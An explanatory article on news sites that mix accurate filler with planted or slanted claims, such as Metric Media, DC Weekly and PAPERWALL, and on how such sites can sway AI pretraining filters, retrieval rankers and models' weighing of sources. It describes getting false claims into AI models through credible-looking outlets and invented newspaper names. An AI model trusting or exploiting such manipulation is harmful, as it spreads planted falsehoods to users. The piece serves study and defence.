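# How Websites That Mix Accurate and Planted Content Mislead AI Judgments of Source Reliability

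## What is a mixed-content website, and where do AI systems judge it?

A mixed-content website publishes mostly accurate material together with a small share of false or covertly partisan claims. Petrol prices, school enrolment figures and stories copied from other outlets make up the accurate part, which takes little effort to produce. The false or partisan claims are the ones the operator wants people to believe. Operators have aimed such sites at human readers for years, but AI systems now use the web too. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and chatbots search the web and answer from what they find. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Accurate material may or may not help them do this, and its effect could differ between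 parts of an AI system.

### What such a site contains

The cheap, accurate material is the *filler*. North Boston News, which presents itself as a community news site, has plenty. When GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, looked at its front page, several of the stories were about where to find the cheapest petrol in Essex County. A sister site, the Cape Cod Ledger, was running a batch of stories on petrol prices and school enrolment. (There is no such place as North Boston.)

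A *planted claim* is a false or covertly partisan statement that a website's operator wants readers to believe. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It published an invented story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the story on social media.

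*Credibility laundering* means giving a claim unearned credibility by publishing it where the surrounding material or appearance suggests a trustworthy source. The yacht story gained credibility this way from DC Weekly, which had a professional template, fictional journalists and a constant stream of other news. Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023 and think the other news served mainly as a backdrop. The site helped to spread over a dozen invented narratives. An analyst interviewed by Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, said a legitimate-looking site could cost as little as "$20 and a WordPress subscription". Many writers use "laundering" more broadly, for a chain of sites that cite one another until nobody can tell where a claim began, but the narrower sense is the relevant one here.

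DC Weekly, however, is better evidence of how a site mixes accurate and planted content than of how much of each it contains. Until September 2023 it copied mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that it used a language model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Stray notes in the published text show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and the US government. Much of the site's filler was therefore slanted too, and Wack and colleagues counted and classified the articles but did not fact-check them.

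A *pink slime site* looks like an independent local newspaper but belongs to a centrally run network, usually with undisclosed political or commercial backing. The largest known network is Metric Media, which operates North Boston News. In *NELA-PS*, a dataset of articles from pink slime sites, Horne and Gruppi (2024) contrast these sites, which pose as neutral and local and work as a network, with openly partisan national outlets such as Breitbart. The funding of either kind may be equally hard to trace. "Pink slime" describes who runs a site and what it pretends to be, while "mixed-content" describes what it publishes. Many sites are both, but DC Weekly, a mixed-content site, did not pose as a small-town paper.

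### False, slanted, concealed

People often confuse three complaints about these sites. One is that a statement is false, like the yacht story. Another is that a story is accurate but slanted. Horne and Gruppi recount that after the 2020 US election, stories about rejection rates for absentee ballots appeared across the Metric Media network. Such a story can give the official figure correctly and still be slanted, because of the choice of subject and its repetition across many sites.

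The remaining complaint is that these sites hide their owners, sometimes only partly. North Boston News names Metric Media, but Metric Media's website doesn't give contact details or name its leaders. Emily Bell, who founded the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, told GBH that the company is deliberately structured to make it hard to know where the money comes from.

Falsehood, slant and hidden ownership can occur separately. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that the New York Times is sometimes fairly left-leaning while factually accurate. The newspaper's owner is also publicly known. An honest paper with a named owner can print something false by mistake. A site can also have a slant and a hidden owner without ever publishing a false sentence, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Metric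 Media is not an example of this, since GBH cites a Duke University report that its sites have carried the false assertion that the 2020 election was stolen. But an AI system that only compares statements with evidence will miss slant and concealment, however accurate its comparisons become.

### An invented site

A hypothetical local news site has 1,000 articles. Of these, 980 are accurate, routine items such as petrol prices, enrolment figures, road closures and rewritten press releases. The other 20 are false, and all of them are about one candidate for the town council. They have the same layout and flat tone as the rest, and no page names the site's owner. A voter who looks up the candidate on the site will find only false articles, even though 98 per cent of the site's articles are accurate.

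### Three points of judgment

An AI system can meet this site at three different moments, with different information each time.

The *pretraining filter* comes earliest. Before a developer trains a language model, a crawler downloads web pages in bulk and software strips out the menus and advertisements. Simple rules then drop pages whose address is on a blocklist, or whose text looks like spam because it is too short or too repetitive. Often a classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, scores the remaining pages, and the developer keeps those above some cut-off. The filter works from the text and the address and does not normally check whether anything is true, so a false article about the candidate in tidy newspaper prose looks much like a true article about a road closure. It also mostly judges pages one at a time, which means something like a thousand separate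 decisions for the invented site.

The *retrieval ranker* scores pages when somebody asks a question. The system turns the question into one or more searches, pulls candidate pages from an index, and passes the few with the highest scores to the model. The score depends on how well the text matches the search, and often also on signals about the site, such as links from other sites. *PageRank*, the best-known link measure, gives more weight to links from pages that themselves attract many links. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) compares PageRank rankings of news sites with human reliability scores, on the idea that the sites a site is linked with help indicate its reliability. Some companies also hold data on how people move between sites, which a page's text doesn't contain. *Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (Pereira, Greene and colleagues, 2023) used traffic logs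 from Microsoft's Edge browser to identify misinformation sites. For a question about the council candidate, the 20 false articles compete with whatever else has been written about the candidate.

The last stage is *the model's own weighing*. The model receives a few passages, usually with a site name or address attached, and has to write an answer. It normally no longer has the link data, so it can judge the passages only by their wording, the site's name, and anything it learned about that name in training.

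A source's name alone can influence which claim a model favours. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly downloadable models pairs of tables that disagreed about a made-up person, building or event, and asked which value was right. They then attached a source to each table and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Every model favoured a table with a source over one without. When both had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers had invented the newspapers by putting fictional place names into templates such as "The … Herald". Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

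The experiment gave the models nothing else to go on, so it was reasonable for them to prefer a newspaper to a stranger. The models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters, are also well behind the best systems of late 2026. Still, anyone can invent a newspaper name like North Boston News.

The system does not receive reliable information about ownership at any of these points. A page may name an owner, but the site's operator wrote that statement. Company registers and tax filings are better evidence, and a model with a search tool could look for them, but it would then be investigating the site rather than just judging the page.

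### Rating a domain, an article or a claim

Testing how AI systems handle unreliable sites requires an independent measure of reliability, which can apply at one of three levels. A claim-level rating covers a single statement. Fact-checkers produce these ratings, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also keeps a feed of known false claims. An article-level rating covers one story. For example, Ad Fontes Media's *FactCheck.org Bias and Reliability* explains a scheme that gives an article one score for reliability, from 0 to 64, and another for bias, from −42 to +42. A domain-level rating gives a whole website one score.

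A thorough claim-level or article-level check of the invented site would identify the 20 false stories and clear the other 980, but a domain-level score is a single number for all 1,000.

Researchers mostly use domain-level scores because fact-checkers can review only a tiny fraction of what appears online. This approach assumes, as Lin and colleagues put it, that journalistic standards differ systematically between domains. They acknowledge the weakness that mixed-content sites exploit: a domain's content is rarely if ever uniform in quality, and poor sites often reprint good reporting from agencies such as the Associated Press.

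The ratings that appear most often in this research come from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine pass-or-fail tests worth 100 points in total. Trained journalists apply the tests and ask the publisher for comment before failing a site on any of them. The last column below is an interpretation, not part of NewsGuard's scheme.

| NewsGuard's test | Points | Mainly catches |
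|---|---|---|
| No false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Falsehood |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | All three |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | Falsehood |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | Slant |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Falsehood |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Concealment |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Concealment |
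| Says who is in charge | 5 | Concealment |
| Names its writers | 5 | Concealment |

Suppose a site publishes nothing false but hides its owner, editor and writers. NewsGuard would deduct 17.5 points, leaving a score of 82.5, which it labels "Generally Credible". If the analyst also decides that the site pushes an undisclosed political line, the site can fail the tests on responsible presentation and on opinion, which would lower its score to 52. NewsGuard counts sites below 60 as unreliable, so the rating of a front that publishes nothing false depends largely on a human judgment about slant.

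The wording of the 22-point test also matters for mixed content. In an earlier version, which *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* reproduces, the test was whether a site "repeatedly" publishes false content. Twenty false stories about one candidate would seem to meet that description. In the April 2026 version, the test is whether the falsehoods reach a "significant level", meaning that a visitor risks being seriously misled on important topics. An analyst would have to decide whether one council race is important enough. NewsGuard's analysts do not seem to be easily swayed by accurate content such as petrol prices. GBH found North Boston News in the lowest band, for sites that score under 40.

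Media Bias/Fact Check is a smaller operation in which one primary editor has the final word. Its *Methodology* describes a factual score from 0 (best) to 10, with failed fact checks making up 40 per cent, sourcing 25, transparency 25 and one-sidedness 10. A small local site that no fact-checker has examined could therefore do well on the largest component. With the worst possible mark for transparency and perfect marks elsewhere, it would score 2.5, or "Mostly Factual", although the editors typically mark such a site down further and may class it as "Questionable" if the secrecy is severe. Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories. Five stories from the invented site would usually include none of the false ones, but reviewers may read more because its ownership is unclear.

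Researchers use these ratings because they are readily available, cover thousands of sites and broadly agree with one another. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, so agreement was substantial overall but weak between some sets. Media Bias/Fact Check cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that mention it. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* uses both services so that its results do not depend on one organisation's definition.

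Studies also use different NewsGuard cut-offs. Pereira and colleagues treat any site scoring under 60 as a misinformation site, while *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) sets the cut-off for low credibility at 30. The Bluesky researchers could match NewsGuard scores to only 16 per cent of the posts that contained a link. Counts based on such ratings leave out pink slime sites that no one has rated yet.

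NewsGuard is also in a political fight, which the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker recounts in *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In late 2024 Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused the company of being part of a "censorship cartel", and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of leading advertising boycotts against conservative and independent media. The FTC demanded its records in May 2025. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, and in April the FTC withdrew the demand, saying a settlement with three advertising groups had made it unnecessary. The settlement stops the groups from directing advertisers' spending based on judgments of journalistic standards unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC denies retaliating against NewsGuard. A judge refused NewsGuard an injunction, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm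 From FTC Orders* reports that an appeals panel has since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company suffered.

The Complexity Science Hub (2025), a research centre in Vienna, examined NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries and found no evidence of bias against conservative outlets. It attributed the lower scores of right-leaning American sites to many of them skipping basic editorial practices. One of its researchers, Jana Lasser, also co-wrote the comparison of six rating sets, so the two studies are not fully independent. The centre warned against sorting sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy, because small changes in the database can then change the results substantially. It recommends using the full point score instead.

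*Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) criticizes NewsGuard for leaving political alignment out of its criteria, which is nearly the opposite of Ferguson's complaint. The paper argues that readers and experts both use political alignment as a criterion, and that people who spread misinformation find it comparatively hard to disguise. It also suggests that a company that rates news sites has a commercial interest in looking neutral. Media Bias/Fact Check does rate political lean, on a separate scale built around American politics. But it bases that rating largely on what a site publishes, and 980 of the invented site's 1,000 articles have no political content.

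## What do the documented networks publish?

No documented network divides as clearly as the invented site, with its 980 routine stories and 20 false ones. Researchers have collected millions of articles from some networks, but they have mostly sorted them by subject, author or tone and seldom checked whether they were true. The best-measured case is Metric Media, the company behind North Boston News.

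### Metric Media

In October 2019 the *Lansing State Journal* revealed that Metric Media owned about three dozen local news sites in Michigan. Other newspapers soon found more. That December, *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), by Priyanjana Bengani of the Tow Center, described at least 450 connected sites in an article for Columbia Journalism Review. Five companies ran them, and Brian Timpone, a conservative businessman, had some association with each. His earlier company, Journatic, had caused a scandal in 2012 with fake bylines, made-up quotations and plagiarism. Metric Media had launched 189 of the 450 sites in the previous year, and by August 2020 the whole network had more than 1,200 sites.

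Bengani collected more than 15,000 different stories that those 189 sites published over two weeks. About 100 carried a human writer's name, and the rest came from automated services or press releases. The automated stories drew on figures from federal agencies and GasBuddy, a company that tracks petrol prices. The sites also ran scattered stories that quoted Republican officials calling the impeachment of Donald Trump a witch hunt and quoted no Democrats.

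In a later, longer study, *Local Journalism without Journalists?*, Royal and Napoli used a program to visit 999 of the network's sites every day from 16 November 2020 to 1 February 2021 and record about 217,000 different articles. They classed an article as automatic if the byline was "Metric Media News Service" or the name of the site itself. To test that rule, they compared the vocabulary of articles whose headlines followed the same pattern, leaving out names and very common words. The average similarity was 0.92, where 1 means identical vocabulary.

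By this measure, 97 per cent of the articles were generated automatically. A template about local petrol prices appeared more than 20,000 times. Other stories gave the number of inmates in a prison (at least 1,218), the number of seventh-graders in a school district (1,618) or the number of professional licences issued in Los Angeles in one week (2).

Some of the templates used for the 97 per cent of stories that were automatic were political, so the planted content was not limited to the other 3 per cent. One template produced stories for every state on how high its top tax rate could go under Joe Biden's plan. Another produced stories on the grades that the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, gave state governors for their finances. These two templates produced 0.43 per cent of the automatic stories but accounted for 64 per cent of the times an automatic story appeared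 on a front page. Nearly 99 per cent of the automatic stories never reached a front page.

The mixture therefore depends on which pages are examined. In each state a "hub" site, such as Georgia's *Peach Tree Times*, supplied stories to the others. Royal and Napoli looked informally at the hubs and found almost nothing but state and national politics. On an average day, the hubs had originally published 43 per cent of the stories on the network's front pages. A person opening one of those pages would often have seen politics, while a crawler downloading the whole archive would have collected mostly licence counts and petrol prices. Only one of the almost 3,600 links in articles by the company's own writers led to an automated story.

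Royal and Napoli also looked at what people wrote for the network after the 2020 election, when Trump was falsely alleging that fraud had cost him the presidency. They compared the three states with the narrowest margins, all of which his campaign was contesting, with a random group of other states. Between election day and 8 January, stories about electoral fraud made up 78 per cent of the human-written articles in Georgia, 76 per cent in Arizona and 71 per cent in Wisconsin. The median in the comparison states was 16 per cent. After Congress certified the result, the number of human-written stories on the Georgia sites fell from 130 in about two months to 3 in the next three and a half weeks.

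In November, the Georgia sites also ran 143 templated stories about absentee ballots, each covering one county. The stories suggested that officials were rejecting suspiciously few ballots, which Trump also complained about. All 143 stories count towards the 97 per cent.

Horne and Gruppi later cited 76 per cent as the share of the network's human-written stories that were about fraud, but that figure is the average for the three contested states. The figures for the comparison states show that the overall share must have been much lower. More importantly, Royal and Napoli coded each story's subject, not its truth, and a story about fraud allegations can report that a court rejected them. The evidence that Metric Media has published outright falsehoods comes from reporters and researchers who examined particular stories, so it cannot be used to calculate what percentage of the network's stories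 are false.

Horne and Gruppi's NELA-PS is the largest collection, with 7,910,965 articles that 1,093 sites published between March 2021 and January 2024. Metric Media's 967 sites account for about seven million of them. The average article is 134 words long, compared with 517 in a group of genuine local papers. Output came in bursts, ranging from about 1,000 to 30,000 articles a day between May 2021 and May 2023, while the genuine papers mostly stayed between 1,500 and 3,500. Horne and Gruppi matched near-identical texts from part of the period and found that the network had copied about 12,400 articles from the Associated Press and 36,000 from real local outlets. This copied news is much better material than petrol prices, but there is little of it compared with the text that the sites copied from one another.

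In *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, Cordeiro used a program that scores the emotional tone of words on about 7,500 Metric Media headlines and summaries. It rated 62 per cent neutral, 27 per cent positive and 11 per cent negative. These results fit the idea of a bland façade, but such a program cannot detect partisan slant, and it might well have rated the ballot stories from Georgia neutral.

Chau Tong and colleagues at the University of Missouri doubt that these sites have a consistent slant. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *The surprising truth about 'pink slime' journalism* reported their early results in April 2025, when their analysis of nearly eight million articles had covered 11 states. Conservative politicians got more coverage in conservative states, left-leaning politicians got more in left-leaning states, and the two roughly cancelled out. This is a good reason not to assume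 that every such site is propaganda, but it is weaker evidence about planted material. Templates that list donations or votes will naturally name whoever holds office locally, and a few hundred commissioned articles would barely change an average over millions.

Payment records are more revealing. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024), four political action committees (bodies that raise and spend money on elections) and four nonprofits paid the network more than $14 million in 2021 and 2022. An earlier investigation, Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6m election boost from PACs*, turned up articles promoting candidates whom the paying committees supported. The arrangement had a precedent in Illinois. In 2015 and 2016 a committee run by Dan Proft, a conservative radio host, paid one of Timpone's companies over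 $300,000 for newspaper advertising on behalf of twenty candidates' campaigns. NPR (2022) reviewed print editions of Proft's papers and found no clear disclosure of their agenda. (A complaint that Proft's papers had republished campaign material in the guise of community news ended in dismissal in 2019.)

The network is still active. In the summer of 2025, Timpone sent more than a hundred records requests to public universities asking what their courses taught, according to Emily Bell's *Pink Slime Never Went Away* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025).

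### Left-leaning networks and the disputed label

Conservative groups built most of the early sites. Philip Napoli, who also co-wrote the Metric Media study, told the *Texas Observer* (*‘Pink Slime’ Journalism Finds a Home in Texas’ News Deserts*) that more than 400 of 440 partisan local sites in another of his studies leaned conservative. But Democrats have copied the method. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described at least 51 sites with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald. They all used the same template, mixing aggregated local news and short items on sports teams and attractions with heavily slanted stories that promoted Democratic candidates and attacked their opponents.

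The 2026 midterm elections brought more of these sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin in key races for the House of Representatives. *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that Tow Center researchers counted more than sixty sites in Ohio alone that look like local outlets but belong to partisan networks on both sides.

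One of the Ohio sites, TiffinOhio.net, fills its pages mostly with stories republished from established newsrooms, where Metric Media used templates. Its original articles are largely critical of Republicans. They carry the byline of either the publisher, Dylan Poe, who has worked on Democratic campaigns, or one of four staff reporters whose identities the researchers could not confirm. The company that runs the site is registered at a Chicago apartment. In roughly the last three months of the campaign, Democratic groups paid over $1 million to advertise TiffinOhio stories on Facebook. The researchers do not accuse the site of publishing anything false.

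Social media advertising for pink slime sites is common. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (2026) puts spending on these advertisements before key elections in the millions of dollars. An advertisement takes the reader straight to one chosen story, past the filler. The rest of the site matters to that reader only if they look around afterwards to see whether the source seems genuine.

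The pink slime label is harder to apply to partisan outlets that employ real reporters. NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) lists Courier Newsroom, The American Independent and States Newsroom as pink slime alongside Metric Media. Courier, founded in 2019 by the Democratic strategist Tara McGowan, runs sites in swing states, each with its own staff. States Newsroom is a nonprofit whose reporters cover state governments. Columbia Journalism Review's *The rise of partisan local newsrooms* distinguishes pink slime from a group of outlets that usually have real ties to their areas and produce solid journalism, although politics steers their coverage and some take money from candidates or political committees. Courier looks much closer to that group than to a site with 20,000 petrol stories.

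The same difficulty arises on the right. Texas Scorecard, chaired by the conservative donor Tim Dunn, sent Texas A&M University and its parent system 117 records requests between late 2022 and 2024, according to a student newspaper that Bell quotes. Texas Scorecard also published more than 100 stories about the university. Filing records requests is ordinary reporting work, even when the aim is political. NewsGuard's broader use of the term makes sense for warning readers about undisclosed backing. It is less useful for studying mixed content, because Courier and Texas Scorecard mainly publish partisan reporting and do not rely on filler to look like newsrooms.

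### How many sites there are

Claims about growth usually rely on NewsGuard's running count. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) counted 1,202 sites, and the count was 1,265 in June 2024. Demokraatti's *Poliittiset mainossivustot hämäävät USA-välivaalien äänestäjiä* (2026), which carries an AFP report, gives the latest figure as just under 1,200, including about twenty sites that NewsGuard identified in 2026. The same report says the number has grown rapidly in recent years.

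NewsGuard's count of these sites rose from 1,202 in 2022 to 1,265 in 2024 only because the 2024 total included 64 sites from a Russian operation. The count has since fallen. It has overtaken the number of daily newspapers in the United States, now below 1,000, mainly because newspapers have kept closing.

The number of sites is also a poor measure of activity. Metric Media alone probably supplies most of the list, and nearly two-thirds of the sites that Royal and Napoli watched published no human-written stories of their own in 78 days. The company's own count is no more reliable. GBH found that the company claimed on its website in 2025 to have more than 1,300 sites, which is more than NewsGuard counts for all operators combined. Spending on promotion may be a better measure. By the end of August 2026, two networks, the Republican-linked One Nation and the Democratic-leaning American Independent,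 had spent over $800,000 that year promoting their articles on Facebook and Instagram.

### State-linked networks

The 64 Russian sites belong to a network that NewsGuard attributes to John Mark Dougan, who once worked as a deputy sheriff in Florida and fled to Moscow when he came under investigation for hacking and extortion. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes all 167 of Dougan's sites as posing as local news outlets, and other writers often repeat that figure. The week before, NewsGuard had announced that only 64 of the 167 do so, under names like The Boston Times and The Miami Chronicle.

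Their planted claims are much bolder than anything in the Metric Media studies. One story said that a Secret Service agent called Greg Robertson had found a wiretap at Trump's Florida home. It relied on a "leaked" recording and came from two of Dougan's sites, the Flagstaff Post and the Houston Post. The Secret Service told NewsGuard that it had no record of an employee with that name, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, concluded that the recording was AI-generated. Another invented story said that an Egyptian journalist had been murdered for reporting that Zelenskyy's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million mansion.

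According to Sadeghi, these claims usually start with a supposed whistleblower or journalist in a YouTube video, posted by an account with few followers. Dozens of obscure websites, including the imitation newspapers, then report the video as news. Eventually Russian government sites and mainstream outlets pick it up.

Sadeghi says that the network uses AI to generate content but gives no breakdown of that content. Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company, looked more closely at the filler in May 2024 and named the operation CopyCop. Its analysts found sites taking articles from real outlets, such as Fox News and Al Jazeera, and using a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. They linked the sites' infrastructure to DC Weekly and to Dougan. CopyCop and "Dougan's network" are therefore largely two names for one operation, and adding their site counts together would count many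 sites twice. In September 2025, Recorded Future reported that the operation had added at least 200 sites since March, aimed mainly at the United States, France and Canada.

Researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly earlier, in December 2023, by tracing how its stories spread. Its claim about Zelenskyy's yachts is also among the false narratives that NewsGuard connects with Dougan. Wack and colleagues later found that the site published more, and on a wider range of subjects, after its operators began using a language model. They also showed people articles from before and after the change, and the later ones were no less persuasive. The rewritten articles that served as a backdrop were still slanted.

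The content of one Chinese network comes closer to neutral filler. In February 2024 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries across Europe, Asia and Latin America. It called the campaign PAPERWALL and attributed it to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen. The sites mostly carried commercial press releases, mixed with Chinese state media stories, conspiracy theories about the United States and personal attacks on critics of the Chinese government. *Il Foglio*, an Italian newspaper, had exposed some of the Italian-language sites the previous autumn.

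The operators of PAPERWALL routinely deleted the attacks some time after publishing them. A researcher who samples such a site a few months later may therefore find almost nothing except press releases and conclude that it is a dull commercial operation. Any measured proportion of planted material depends on when somebody collected the pages. (The Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of sites that mostly reposts pro-Kremlin material, has little filler of this kind.)

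### Borrowed names

Operators also exploit the reputations of earlier newspapers by reusing their names. Two of the names in Dougan's network, The Houston Post and The Arizona Observer, once belonged to real newspapers. A reader who vaguely remembers the old title could mistake the new site for its continuation, and a database that still lists the title could lead to the same mistake.

Metric Media has bought existing newspapers, including the *Kern Valley Sun* in California and the *Mount Vernon News* in Ohio, which was about 80 years old and had been independent. In October 2020, after the takeover, a water main burst in Mount Vernon and the whole city had to boil its water. Royal and Napoli recount that the paper did not cover it for several days, so city leaders sent out text alerts. A Republican council member called the paper "basically just a bunch of press releases". The paper later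 took on a more political role. In an investigation republished on journalism professor Dan Kennedy's website, ProPublica, Floodlight and the Tow Center reported that misinformation about solar power spread through the surrounding county and that the paper helped fossil fuel interests fight solar power.

The *Indian Defense Review*, once the website of a peer-reviewed journal about the Indian military, has changed even more. By late 2025 it was publishing articles about signs of Atlantis and how to clean windows, the Tow Center found in *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The site resembles many others that lead back to an Algerian company specialising in search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank highly in search results).

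The Tow Center found one of these networks by accident. It had set up an AI agent to flag news sites that cited its research, and the agent began flagging quotations from "Dr. Emily Bell" about Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. Bell never said any of them and does not have a doctorate. One of the articles, on a site called Berawang News, carried the byline of John M. Anderson and the career summary of a real journalist of that name, who has no connection to the site. Another site credited the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects including football and the price of Bitcoin. A supposed Canadian technology firm published statistics from Tow Center reports that do not exist.

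The operators of these sites probably do not care what anyone believes about Grokipedia. The invented quotations look like false filler for pages meant to attract search traffic, rather than planted claims. Dan Kennedy gave GBH a similar example, a murder in New Jersey that puzzled the police until they realised that a site's AI had made it up. A template that copies a number from a government database rarely introduces such errors, but readers cannot assume that filler written by a language model is accurate.

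### Which cases fit the pattern

PAPERWALL comes closest to mixing accurate content with planted falsehoods, although its press releases are accurate only in a loose sense. Dougan's sites contain planted falsehoods, but much of their filler is slanted. Metric Media has the most accurate filler, but most of what it mixes in is slanted rather than demonstrably false. The Democratic-leaning sites in the table are slanted and mostly disclose little about their backing, but the investigations described here document no pattern of falsehood.

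| Case and operator | Filler | Planted or slanted material | Measured share | Documented by | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric Media (companies linked to Brian Timpone) | Templated data stories, press releases, copied news | Conservative stories, some of them false | 97% automatic, including some political templates | *Lansing State Journal*; Columbia Journalism Review; Royal and Napoli | Partial: mostly slanted |
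| Network of 51 sites (Democratic-aligned) | Local news digests, sports, attractions | Stories favouring Democratic candidates | None | Axios | Slanted and opaque |
| TiffinOhio (NorthStar Civic Media) | Republished professional journalism | Original stories critical of Republicans | "Mostly" republished | Columbia Journalism Review | Slanted and opaque |
| Courier Newsroom | Little; has its own reporters | Left-leaning coverage | None | NewsGuard | Slanted; label disputed |
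| Dougan's network, or CopyCop | News rewritten by AI | Invented scandals about Ukraine and US politics | None | NewsGuard; Recorded Future | Good, but the filler is often slanted |
| DC Weekly (same operation) | Copied, later AI-rewritten, partisan news | Over a dozen invented narratives | Articles counted but not fact-checked | Clemson University; Wack and colleagues | Good, but the filler is often slanted |
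| PAPERWALL (Haimai) | Commercial press releases | State media stories, conspiracy theories, attacks on critics | Press releases the large majority; no exact figure | *Il Foglio*; Citizen Lab | Closest |
| *Indian Defense Review* (operator unconfirmed) | Search-traffic articles, some with invented quotations | None identified | None | Columbia Journalism Review | Poor: the filler itself is false |

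## Why does accurate filler raise an estimate of reliability?

The invented site, with 980 accurate articles and 20 false ones about a council candidate, shows most clearly how filler affects a rating. To keep the sums simple, this example counts each article as one statement and assumes that somebody has checked all 1,000 correctly.

### Two estimates from the same articles

*Pooled reliability* is the share of all a site's checked statements that are true, whatever their subject. For the invented site, that is 980 out of 1,000. A percentage can mislead when few statements have been checked. If a site's only checked statement is true, its score is 100%, but one statement is too little evidence to conclude that the site is always right.

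One standard remedy is to start from a *uniform prior*. Before seeing any evidence, the checker treats every level of reliability, from never right to always right, as equally likely. The probability that the next statement is true is then the number of true statements plus one, divided by the number checked plus two, as if the checker had already seen one true statement and one false one. With no evidence, the estimate is 1/2. One true statement raises it to 2/3, and ten raise it to 11/12. After a few hundred statements, these two imaginary statements have little effect on the estimate. For the whole site, it is 981/1,002, or 0.98.

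*Topic-conditional reliability* is the share of a site's statements on one subject that are true. None of the 20 statements about the candidate is true, so the same formula gives 1/22, or 0.05. (It does not give zero, because 20 false statements do not prove that the next one will be false.)

The pooled estimate assumes that every statement on a site has the same chance of being accurate, so a correct petrol price counts as evidence about the candidate stories. But a dishonest site would publish correct petrol prices too. Suppose honest local sites and partisan fronts both copy their prices from the same database and get them right 99 per cent of the time. A reader who starts out thinking a site is equally likely to be either should still think so after 980 correct prices, because each price was just as likely to appear on a front as on an honest site. Filler raises the estimate only when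 the estimation method ignores how likely a dishonest site is to publish the same filler.

### Reading only part of the site

Few raters read 1,000 articles. If a site has 980 accurate articles and 20 planted ones, a rater who reads five at random will miss every planted one about 90 per cent of the time, and one who reads twenty will miss them all about two-thirds of the time. A rater would need to read 34 articles for a better than even chance of finding a planted one, and 138 for a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the rater recognises a false article on reading it, but checking an obscure local claim could take several phone calls.

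A majority vote does much worse. Some automated systems classify five articles and give the site the most common verdict. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) used this approach as a baseline. The invented site would fail only if at least three of the five articles were planted, which happens about once in 15,000 tries. Voting is a sensible way to keep a classifier's occasional mistakes from changing the result, but it also keeps an occasional planted article from changing it.

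The opposite rule would fail any site with a false article in the sample. It would still pass the invented site nine times out of ten, and it would pass an honest newspaper with mistakes in 2 per cent of its stories at the same rate. Both have a pooled reliability of 0.98, but if the newspaper ran 20 stories about the candidate, most likely all of them would be accurate, and on average fewer than one would be wrong. The pooled figure cannot distinguish the two sites because it does not show which subjects the errors concern.

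### Telling the truth until a lie pays

Economists studied this problem before the web existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In the central case, a decision-maker relies on an informant, who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. In each round, the informant learns which of two situations holds and reports on it. The decision-maker acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter more than others.

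A friend reports truthfully. An enemy who lied in the first round would lose all influence over later and perhaps more important rounds. The enemy therefore does better to tell the truth while little is at stake, and to lie once the immediate gain is worth more than continued trust. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) sums up this line of research as showing that a period of building trust typically comes before the exploitation that destroys it. The paper's own model is of a spy who delays acting on secret information so that the target stays careless. It quotes the tennis player Andre Agassi, who learned to read an opponent's serve but resisted using the knowledge for most of the match.

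A truthful report about a small matter is evidence that an informant is a friend only if some enemies lie about small matters. Suppose that half of 100 informants are friends, who always tell the truth, and the other half are enemies, who tell the truth about small matters half the time. In the first round, 50 friends and 25 enemies report truthfully, so a truthful informant is a friend with probability 50/75, or 0.67. A second truthful report raises that to 0.80. But if every enemy tells the truth about small matters, all 100 informants report truthfully and the probability stays at 0.50 after any number of rounds.

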